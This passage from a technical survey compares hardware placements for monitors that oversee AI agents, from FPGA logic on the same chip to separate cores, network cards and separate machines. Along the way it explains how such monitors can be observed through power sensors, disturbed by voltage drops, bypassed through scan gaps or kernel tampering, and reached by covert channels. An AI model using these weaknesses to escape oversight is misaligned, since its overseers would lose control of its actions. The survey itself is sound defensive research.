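But none of the 39 models was a language model, so there is no direct measurement of this risk. The models the experiment distinguished also had different architectures, meaning they performed different sequences of calculations. Two guard models with the same architecture but different weights would perform nearly the same sequence, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to tell such a pair apart. They also did not test a monitor that shares the logic with other busy circuits, whose activity would blur the readings. They leave Intel's chips and protected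 environments inside FPGAs for future work.

### Which results need a hostile circuit

| Effect | Source | Hostile circuit in the logic? | Shared supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends data to a circuit | Gross and colleagues | Yes, to receive | Yes |
| Software signals by changing clock or voltage settings | Lara-Nino | Only if the receiver is in the logic | Yes, for voltage |
| Circuits make software fail | Mahmoud and colleagues, Gross and colleagues | Yes, to waste power | Yes |
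| A circuit reconstructs another circuit's inputs | Etim and colleagues | Yes, to observe | Yes |
| Software identifies the model running in the logic | Zhang and colleagues | No | No |

An owner who reviews every circuit and controls which ones are loaded has therefore addressed most of these results. The exceptions are the current sensors and any control that software has over the regulators.

### Matching each defence to its channel

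| Defence | Messages through the supply | Errors from voltage drops | Software reading current sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rails for processor and logic | Greatly weakens them | Protects each side from the other | No protection |
| Sensors out of the processor's reach | No protection | No protection | Closes the channel |
| Coarser readings | No protection | No protection | Depends on how coarse they are |
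| Constant activity in the monitor | No protection | No protection | Hides changes in the monitor's work |
| Screening circuits before loading | Removes known types of receiver | Removes known types of power-wasting circuit | No protection, as no hostile circuit is involved |

#### Separate rails

A rail is a supply line with its own regulated voltage. If the processor and the logic have separate rails, a surge of current on one side affects the other's voltage much less. Some coupling remains through the supply that feeds both rails, and researchers have found weak leakage even between boards that share one power supply.

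Separate rails do not prevent AmpereBleed and may even help it, because a sensor on a rail that feeds only the logic measures the logic's current alone. A sensor on a shared rail would also pick up the processor's much noisier current. An owner who separates the rails should therefore also restrict access to the sensors.

#### Restricted sensor access

Zhang and colleagues recommend allowing only privileged users to read the sensors. This stops an ordinary agent from reading them, but the owner has to update the driver or kernel on every device, and tools that use the readings to detect faults may stop working. It also fails if the attacker controls the kernel, since the kernel determines which users are privileged.

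To protect against that attacker, the owner has to disconnect the sensors from the main processor. A trusted component, such as the platform management unit, could read them instead and pass on only warnings. All eight boards that Zhang and colleagues list, priced from $3,234 to $32,394, are for development or evaluation. A finished product built around the same chip may not need the sensors and can leave them out.

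The chip's own sensors need the same treatment. The Zynq UltraScale+'s built-in system monitor reports voltages and temperatures from several places, including the programmable logic. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes an attack in which unprivileged code on a microcontroller used the chip's voltage converter to observe encryption in the protected part of the chip, precisely enough to recover a key.

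Recent work on other processors also supports restricting access to power readings. *HOMARD* (2026) reports that on Arm chips, power readings that ordinary programs can access revealed how external memory was organised and some of the data in it. In another attack, researchers extracted bytes of an encryption key from virtual machines that AMD's hardware was supposed to protect. AMD responded that on its newer protected machines the technique relies on access to the processor's power-reading interface.

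#### Coarser readings

The AmpereBleed results show that moderate rounding of the sensor readings is not enough to hide which model is running, though administrators rarely need to know a current to the nearest milliampere. The sensors report power in steps of 25 milliwatts and current in steps of 1 milliampere. In the activity test, each additional level raised the current reading by about 40 steps but the power reading by only one or two. Even the coarser power readings identified 98.9% of the models.

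The loss of detail affected the RSA experiment more, where power readings could sort the 17 keys into only five groups. Coarser readings therefore hide small differences within one task better than large differences between tasks. Voltage readings distinguished both poorly, mainly because the regulator holds the voltage nearly constant, so their 11.6% accuracy is weak evidence of how well rounding would work for current.

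#### Constant activity

A monitor can hide its workload by doing the same amount of work all the time. If its rules are fixed, it can do this by running every check on every request, and on dummy data between requests, which takes very little extra energy.

For a guard model, constant activity means processing dummy text whenever there is no real request. The model that Qiao and colleagues ran on a KV260 used less than 5 watts, so running it around the clock would take at most 0.12 kilowatt-hours a day. That is negligible for a server but a lot for a battery-powered robot. If the guard would otherwise run 5% of the time, constant activity could increase its energy use up to twentyfold. Real requests would also have to interrupt the dummy work without a visible change in current.

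A circuit that is constantly active still leaks some information, because its current also depends slightly on the values it processes. Designers commonly protect a signing key with masking, which splits the key into random parts and processes them separately, so the current at any moment depends on random numbers as well as the key.

#### Screening circuits before loading

The survey *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) compares screening to antivirus software. A program examines each configuration file before it is loaded onto the chip and rejects files that contain circuits for sensing or wasting power. The survey found no defences designed specifically for attacks on the processor from the programmable logic, but says that those designed for FPGAs with several users should work.

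Screening looks for known forms, so it has the same weakness as the text patterns in the Aegis monitor. Amazon's cloud service bans one simple type of power-wasting circuit, but researchers have since published other types that its check allows. An owner who can read the source of every circuit should do so and use the automatic scan as a second check. For a purchased accelerator with encrypted files, the scan may be the only check available.

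### Detecting voltage drops

A monitor can also watch its own supply and block all actions when the voltage falls too low. Gross and colleagues suggest slowing the processor's clock and loading a safe configuration into the logic when a sensor detects an attack. If the logic holds an action monitor, the safe configuration would have to include the monitor or at least keep the monitor's outputs blocked, because otherwise an attacker could remove the monitor by triggering the sensor.

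Detection does not stop anyone from observing the monitor, and it can also respond too late to a deliberate voltage drop. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Khalaj Monfared et al., 2025) found that an attacker with physical access could lower an FPGA's voltage so quickly that its clocks stopped before the voltage and clock sensors could trigger the erasure of secrets. The researchers later developed a countermeasure that detects the stopped clock and erases the secrets without a clock signal.

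Ordinary wear also affects the sensors. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Seyed Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) artificially aged an FPGA for 535 hours at 85°C and 20% above its normal voltage. Readings fell by 44% for one type of sensor built in the logic and by 2.6% for another, with most of the change in the first 100 hours. The chip's built-in temperature sensor was returning invalid readings by the 36-hour check, and no alarm went off. An alarm threshold set on a new chip may therefore not stay correct. The figures do not predict how fast a monitor's sensors would drift, because the test conditions were much harsher than normal use.

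Cetin and colleagues point out that a voltage drop can affect one part of a chip more than another, so a sensor next to the monitor may miss a drop that reaches the monitor's circuits. They recommend checking regularly that each sensor still works and adjusting its threshold only within fixed limits and under trusted conditions, so that an attacker cannot gradually shift what counts as normal. For an action monitor, startup is a good time to do this, after the boot loader has loaded the configuration and before Linux or the agent is running.

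## Moving the monitor to another core, chip or machine

Most of the leaks and delays described in the last two sections arise because the monitor and the main processor share a chip. An owner can avoid many of them by moving the monitor further away, but the monitor then usually receives less information about the agent. A monitor on the same chip can read the agent's memory, while one connected over a network gets only what the agent's machine sends.

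Moving the monitor farther from the main processor doesn't always reduce the hardware they share. A monitor on its own processor core often shares a cache with the main processor, while one in programmable logic without a coherent port does not.

### Separate virtual machines and separate cores

The smallest move leaves the monitor on the main processor but gives it its own virtual machine. In Airlock, which takes this approach, the agent's and monitor's virtual machines notify each other through the processor's firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues measured a median round trip of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 microseconds for an existing method. That delay hardly matters for a tool call, but the two virtual machines still share a processor.

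Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Core slicing* that sharing a core is the main weakness of such designs. A modern core keeps traces of whatever ran on it last, for instance in its caches and the circuits that predict a program's next step. Researchers have repeatedly used these traces to extract secrets from protected programs. Core slicing therefore divides a machine into slices, each with its own cores and devices and a fixed part of the memory. Each slice runs its own operating system, with full privileges on those cores.

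Two hardware features keep the slices apart. Registers in each core list the addresses that the core may use, and trusted startup code locks them before any other software runs. After that, even the most privileged software on the core cannot change them. Only a reset of the core clears the locks, and only a small trusted program on a separate management core can trigger that reset.

If an action monitor had its own slice, the agent's kernel could not suspend it, interrupt its cores or write to its memory. The four Cortex-A53 cores of a Zynq UltraScale+ cannot provide this isolation, because the chip's protection units give them all the same ID.

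The slices still share external memory and usually the larger caches. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the caches where the hardware allows it, and they acknowledge that some side channels work between cores. Contention also remains. Carletti and colleagues measured their twelvefold slowdown between cores on one chip, so it applies more directly here than to programmable logic.

A slice cannot read another slice's memory, so the monitor would receive only the data that the agent's slice sent. To make every outside action pass through the monitor, the owner would have to assign all network and storage devices to the monitor's slice.

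Zhou and colleagues built a prototype on a board with four application cores and a smaller management core, using RISC-V, an open processor standard. It protected memory with the processor's existing lockable registers. The board had no IOMMU, so they could not build the feature an action monitor would rely on most, which is giving each slice its own devices. A second prototype, on x86 processors, measured speed but did not enforce the isolation. Programs ran about as fast as on an undivided machine, so the main overhead is the dedicated core. One core is a quarter of a four-core chip and under 2% of a 64-core server.

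### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a processor that separates the two sides further. A hypervisor, which is software that controls what other operating systems on a machine may use, normally runs on the same cores as they do. In Guillotine, the AI model runs only on model cores and the hypervisor only on hypervisor cores. Each group has its own caches and memory, and no wire leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The same kind of barrier protects the payment gate's private memory.

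A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, and then let it continue, but a model core can't do the same to a hypervisor core. Copilot's card could only read memory.

Model cores have no direct connection to network cards, disks or graphics processors. They have to ask for access:

1. The model core writes a request into a small region of memory that both sides can use.
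2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it finds it reasonable, operates the device itself.
4. It writes the result into the shared region and interrupts the model core.

A model core could overwhelm a hypervisor core with interrupts, so a circuit limits how many get through. If each interrupt takes 10 microseconds to handle, 100,000 a second would keep the hypervisor core fully occupied. A limit of 1,000 a second would keep them to at most 1% of its time. The limit would also apply to legitimate requests, so software that transfers a lot of data would have to group many operations into each request.

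This position is close to ideal for an action monitor, because every request to a device has to pass through the monitor, which can also inspect the agent's memory for context. The hypervisor core would have to copy each request before checking it, as the payment gate does. Mickens and colleagues treat the component that detects misbehaviour as a black box, so they also leave open how to decide which requests are reasonable.

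Guillotine is a workshop proposal with no working chip and no measurements of delay or cost. An owner could not add it to an existing processor because it needs different wiring. The design removes shared caches and memory, but the paper does not discuss leakage through a shared power supply.

### A second layer of silicon

A monitor can also go on a second chip in the same package. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes this for AI chips in devices such as cars and drones. The safety layer would either sit above or below the AI chip, connected to it by short vertical wires, or form the base that several chips sit on side by side.

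The layer would process the AI system's inputs and outputs and read sensors for temperature, power and activity in each part of the chip. It would also run backup models, which could take over if the main model seemed compromised. Kurshan and colleagues expect some attacks to show up as unusual activity, such as a sudden load on the part of the chip that handles images.

Activity readings of this kind are much less useful for judging tool calls. A model writing an order does almost the same calculations whether the supplier is real or fake. To be of much use, the monitor would have to read the order itself and be able to block it. Backup models suit a car, which has to keep driving, but an agent is usually safer stopping. A backup model that can act also needs its own monitor.

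The two layers would share a package and its cooling, and probably part of the power delivery network. Kurshan and colleagues expect little extra cost, but the layer has to be designed for a particular chip and assembled with it during manufacturing. TrustGuard's Sentry, a separate chip between the processor and the outside world, is easier to pair with different processors but has no access to their internal sensors.

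### A network card with its own processor

Network cards with their own processors are the easiest of these alternatives to buy today. *SADRA* explains that they suit enforcement because every request to another machine has to pass through the card, and the host can submit requests but cannot change the card's rules. These properties meet two of Anderson's three requirements, but only for requests that leave the machine through that card. Amazon's Nitro cards and NVIDIA's BlueField cards keep security functions out of the host's control.

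NVIDIA states that BlueField runs its security functions in a separate trusted domain, and that they keep working if an attacker takes over the host. It describes three software components for the card:

- DOCA Argus reads the host's memory and reports suspicious activity.
- DOCA Vault checks requests to open, read or write files on networked storage before it allows them.
- DOCA Flow lets developers build packet filters, such as firewalls, that run in the card's hardware.

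These claims come from the maker, as do its speed figures. It says threat detection is up to 1,000 times faster than with software that also installs nothing on the host, and that rules on files and network traffic run at up to 800 gigabits per second.

#### What Argus inspects

Argus is an observing monitor that works much like Copilot. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it reads the kernel's data structures directly from the host's memory and turns them into lists of processes, threads, open files and network connections. It raises an alert if, for example, a program was not in the original software image, a process is hidden, or a program takes its input from a remote connection.

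NVIDIA says Argus extracts information only from kernel structures, so it would not read the text of a tool call. It could still record which program the call started and with what arguments. This partly fills the gap that compiled programs leave in Prempti. But if the host program sends a payment over a connection that is already open, Argus might record only that the connection carried more data.

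The older problems of reading memory from outside also remain. The guide includes a setting for the delay between scans, although NVIDIA describes the monitoring as continuous. Scans every 100 milliseconds would catch a 20-millisecond command only about one time in five. Argus also needs a map of the kernel's data structures. If it can't find one automatically, the owner has to generate one, and do so again after each kernel update.

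The card's isolation protects Argus, but a compromised kernel could still alter the structures before Argus scans them. According to the guide, owners should change the host's IOMMU setting if Argus's reads fail, so the host can evidently affect whether Argus gets any data. Owners should treat failed reads as an alarm, along with the messages Argus sends when it reaches its limit on monitored processes or files.

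#### What the card can block

Vault is an in-line monitor. The card presents networked storage to the host as a local drive, so file requests have to pass through the card. Vault decides on each request according to the file, the type of access and the requesting process. Its information about the process comes from the host's memory, through Argus, so a compromised kernel might be able to make one process look like another. A rule that no process on the host may open a certain file avoids this weakness, because it doesn't depend on which process makes the request.

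A firewall built with Flow can block connections by address and port even when the traffic is encrypted, but these rules do not check the traffic's contents. For example, they could let an agent connect only to the company's bank, but they could not distinguish a genuine payment from a false one.

BlueField still shares PCIe, the host's memory and usually a power supply with the main processor. The owner also has to trust much more code than with a small circuit, since Argus runs in a container with full privileges on the card. NVIDIA says Argus does not affect the host's performance, but Copilot's continuous reading slowed its host, so an owner should measure the effect on their own workload.

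NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform pairs this kind of hardware monitoring with runtime controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). Abdollahi and colleagues adapted the platform's agent runtime, OpenShell, for Airlock. Dividing the work between software and hardware makes sense because the software has more context and the card is harder to tamper with.

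### A checkpoint beside the AI chip

Another option is to place trusted hardware where data enters and leaves the AI chip. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report, describes how to do this for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. FlexHEG is mainly meant to verify how developers use AI chips, for example how much computation went into training a model. A developer could then prove compliance with a regulation or treaty without revealing the model. FlexHEG's parts resemble those of an action monitor, although it isn't designed to judge an agent's actions.

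The guarantee processor is a small processor that measures what the AI chip does, checks the measurements against agreed rules and signs a certificate if the chip has complied. An enclosure protects the processor and the AI chip from physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs for some or all of the checks, because outsiders can audit an FPGA's configuration and its regular structure may make hidden changes easier to find.

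In the stronger version of the design, data and instructions can enter the AI chip only through an interlock. The guarantee processor can inspect this traffic and stop it, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's reports of its own work. The interlock also encrypts data that leaves the enclosure.

An interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which is heaviest close to the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation it would take to encrypt all the traffic at each of three points on an NVIDIA H100, as a share of the chip's own computing power.

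| Connection | Data per second | Estimated encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip to its own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| AI chip to neighbouring AI chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| AI chip to the rest of the machine over PCIe | 128 GB | 0.5% |

These estimates are rough, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. Still, the estimates suggest that an interlock is more practical at PCIe or the network card than at the chip's memory connection. The KV260 board from the earlier examples moves only 19.2 GB per second to and from its memory, so a monitor on such a board could not inspect all the traffic at any of the three points.

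The interlock's advantage for action monitoring is that it could receive the model's output before the host program could change it. But it would not detect what the host program did next, so a compromised kernel could still substitute a harmful request. Much of the traffic would also be intermediate numbers, especially for a model spread over many chips, so the text of a tool call could be hard to find.

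Petrie and Aarne aim for flexHEG to add 1–2% to costs in typical cases. They estimate that if manufacturers built it into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the current ones in leading AI development. Replacing the network card would be quicker, but large data-centre operators have their own network hardware, which would be costly to change.

### Separate boards on one power supply

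A monitor on its own card or board has its own voltage regulators, so activity on the main processor affects its voltage far less than on a shared chip. The boards in one computer usually still share a power supply unit. *C3APSULe* (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, 2020) tested whether this shared supply alone could carry a message.

Giechaskiel and colleagues used four FPGA boards of two types, and power supply units from two manufacturers, rated at 850 and 1,300 watts. In most tests, the boards had no data connection to each other. One board sent bits by switching heavy activity on and off, and a circuit on another board detected the effect. In one measurement, this activity lowered the voltage of a 12-volt supply by only about 18 millivolts. Communication still worked between every pair of boards, in both directions and on both power supplies. They also used a computer's main processor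 and graphics processor as senders.

| Sender | Bits per second | Bits received correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Another FPGA board | 0.1 to 6.1 | 79–100% |
| Main processor | 0.1 to 6.1 | 70–97% |
| Graphics processor | 0.03 to 2.0 | 70–100% |

Guessing would get half of the bits right, so at 79% accuracy, the low end of the range, error correction would leave only about a quarter of the raw speed.

At 6.1 bits per second with no errors, sending a 256-bit key would take 42 seconds and a 1 MB document about 15 days. Separate boards therefore protect large files well but short secrets much less. The channel that Gross and colleagues built between a processor and programmable logic on the same chip was about 2,700 times as fast.

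The tests with the main processor are closest to the case of an action monitor, but they sent data more slowly than the table shows. Giechaskiel and colleagues waited three seconds after starting each load and another three after stopping it, and the table's rates leave out these pauses. The sender also had to keep several processor threads fully busy, which an operator could notice.

As with the on-chip channel, the receiver needs purpose-built circuits, so the danger is another FPGA running someone else's design in the same computer. The experiment doesn't show that a busy processor could cause errors on a separate board.

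The most direct defence is to give the monitor its own power supply unit. Any signal would then have to pass through the mains wiring and two converters. Better regulators and more filtering on the boards would also weaken the signal, at some extra cost.

### A separate machine

A monitor on a separate machine shares no processor, memory or internal bus with the agent. If it also has its own power supply, the main remaining connection is the network cable. An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can reach the monitor only by sending it messages, so the monitor's message parser and network software need the most protection.

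Sending a payment order over a gigabit link adds only a few microseconds of delay, and the payment gate would fit on an inexpensive board like the KV260. A separate machine can give a guard model a graphics processor and as much memory as it needs, without competition from the agent's software. But the owner has another computer to update and secure, and a fail-closed gate stops all payments if that computer breaks down.

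A monitor on a separate machine has less information about the agent's own machine. If an agent deletes a directory from a local disk, nothing crosses the cable, so the monitor can't detect the deletion. The owner can let the monitor control such actions by moving the files to storage that the agent can reach only through the monitor. Airlock does something similar between its two virtual machines, and Vault does it with networked storage. Every file operation then takes longer, and the monitor still can't check temporary files that the agent creates in memory.

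A separate machine is also a good place for the log, even if the monitor runs elsewhere. Abdollahi and colleagues anchor Airlock's audit records in an external, append-only ledger. An attacker who later took over the monitor could add false entries but could not change earlier ones unnoticed.

An owner can put different checks in different places. The payment gate needs only 64 bytes per request and gains little from being near the processor, so a small separate board is usually better for it. Checks on local files need a monitor closer to the agent. The table applies to designs that the owner has configured correctly. Guillotine, the 3D Guard-Layer and flexHEG are proposals, so their rows describe intended behaviour.

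| Placement | Integrity | Complete mediation | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic on the same chip | Strong with locked protection units and no run-time loading | Covers actions that pass through the logic or need its key | Shared memory and power can slow or disturb it | Current sensors and shared memory may leak |
| Separate virtual machine (Airlock) | Depends on the processor's isolation and firmware | Covers the agent's file and network requests | The host can delay or stop it | Shared cores and caches may leak |
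| Dedicated cores (core slicing) | Locked registers keep other cores out | Needs all outside devices in the monitor's slice | The agent can't suspend it, but memory contention remains | Larger caches may leak unless divided |
| Hypervisor cores (Guillotine) | Model cores have no wire to its memory | Covers all requests to devices | Limits on interrupts prevent flooding | Separate caches and memory; power not addressed |
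| Stacked layer (3D Guard-Layer) | Runs on its own layer of silicon | Only if outputs have to pass through it | Shares a package and cooling | Shared heat and power may leak |
| Network card (BlueField) | Isolated from the host, according to NVIDIA | Covers traffic and networked files that pass through the card; Argus only observes | Depends on PCIe and the host's power supply | Isolated from the host, but PCIe timing may leak |
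| Interlock at the AI chip (flexHEG) | An enclosure also resists physical tampering | Covers data entering the AI chip, not the host program's actions | Has to keep up with the chip's traffic | Encrypts data that leaves the enclosure |
| Separate machine | Attackers can reach it only through messages | Covers actions that cross its cable or need its key | Has its own processor and memory, but messages can flood it | Only its answers and their timing are exposed |
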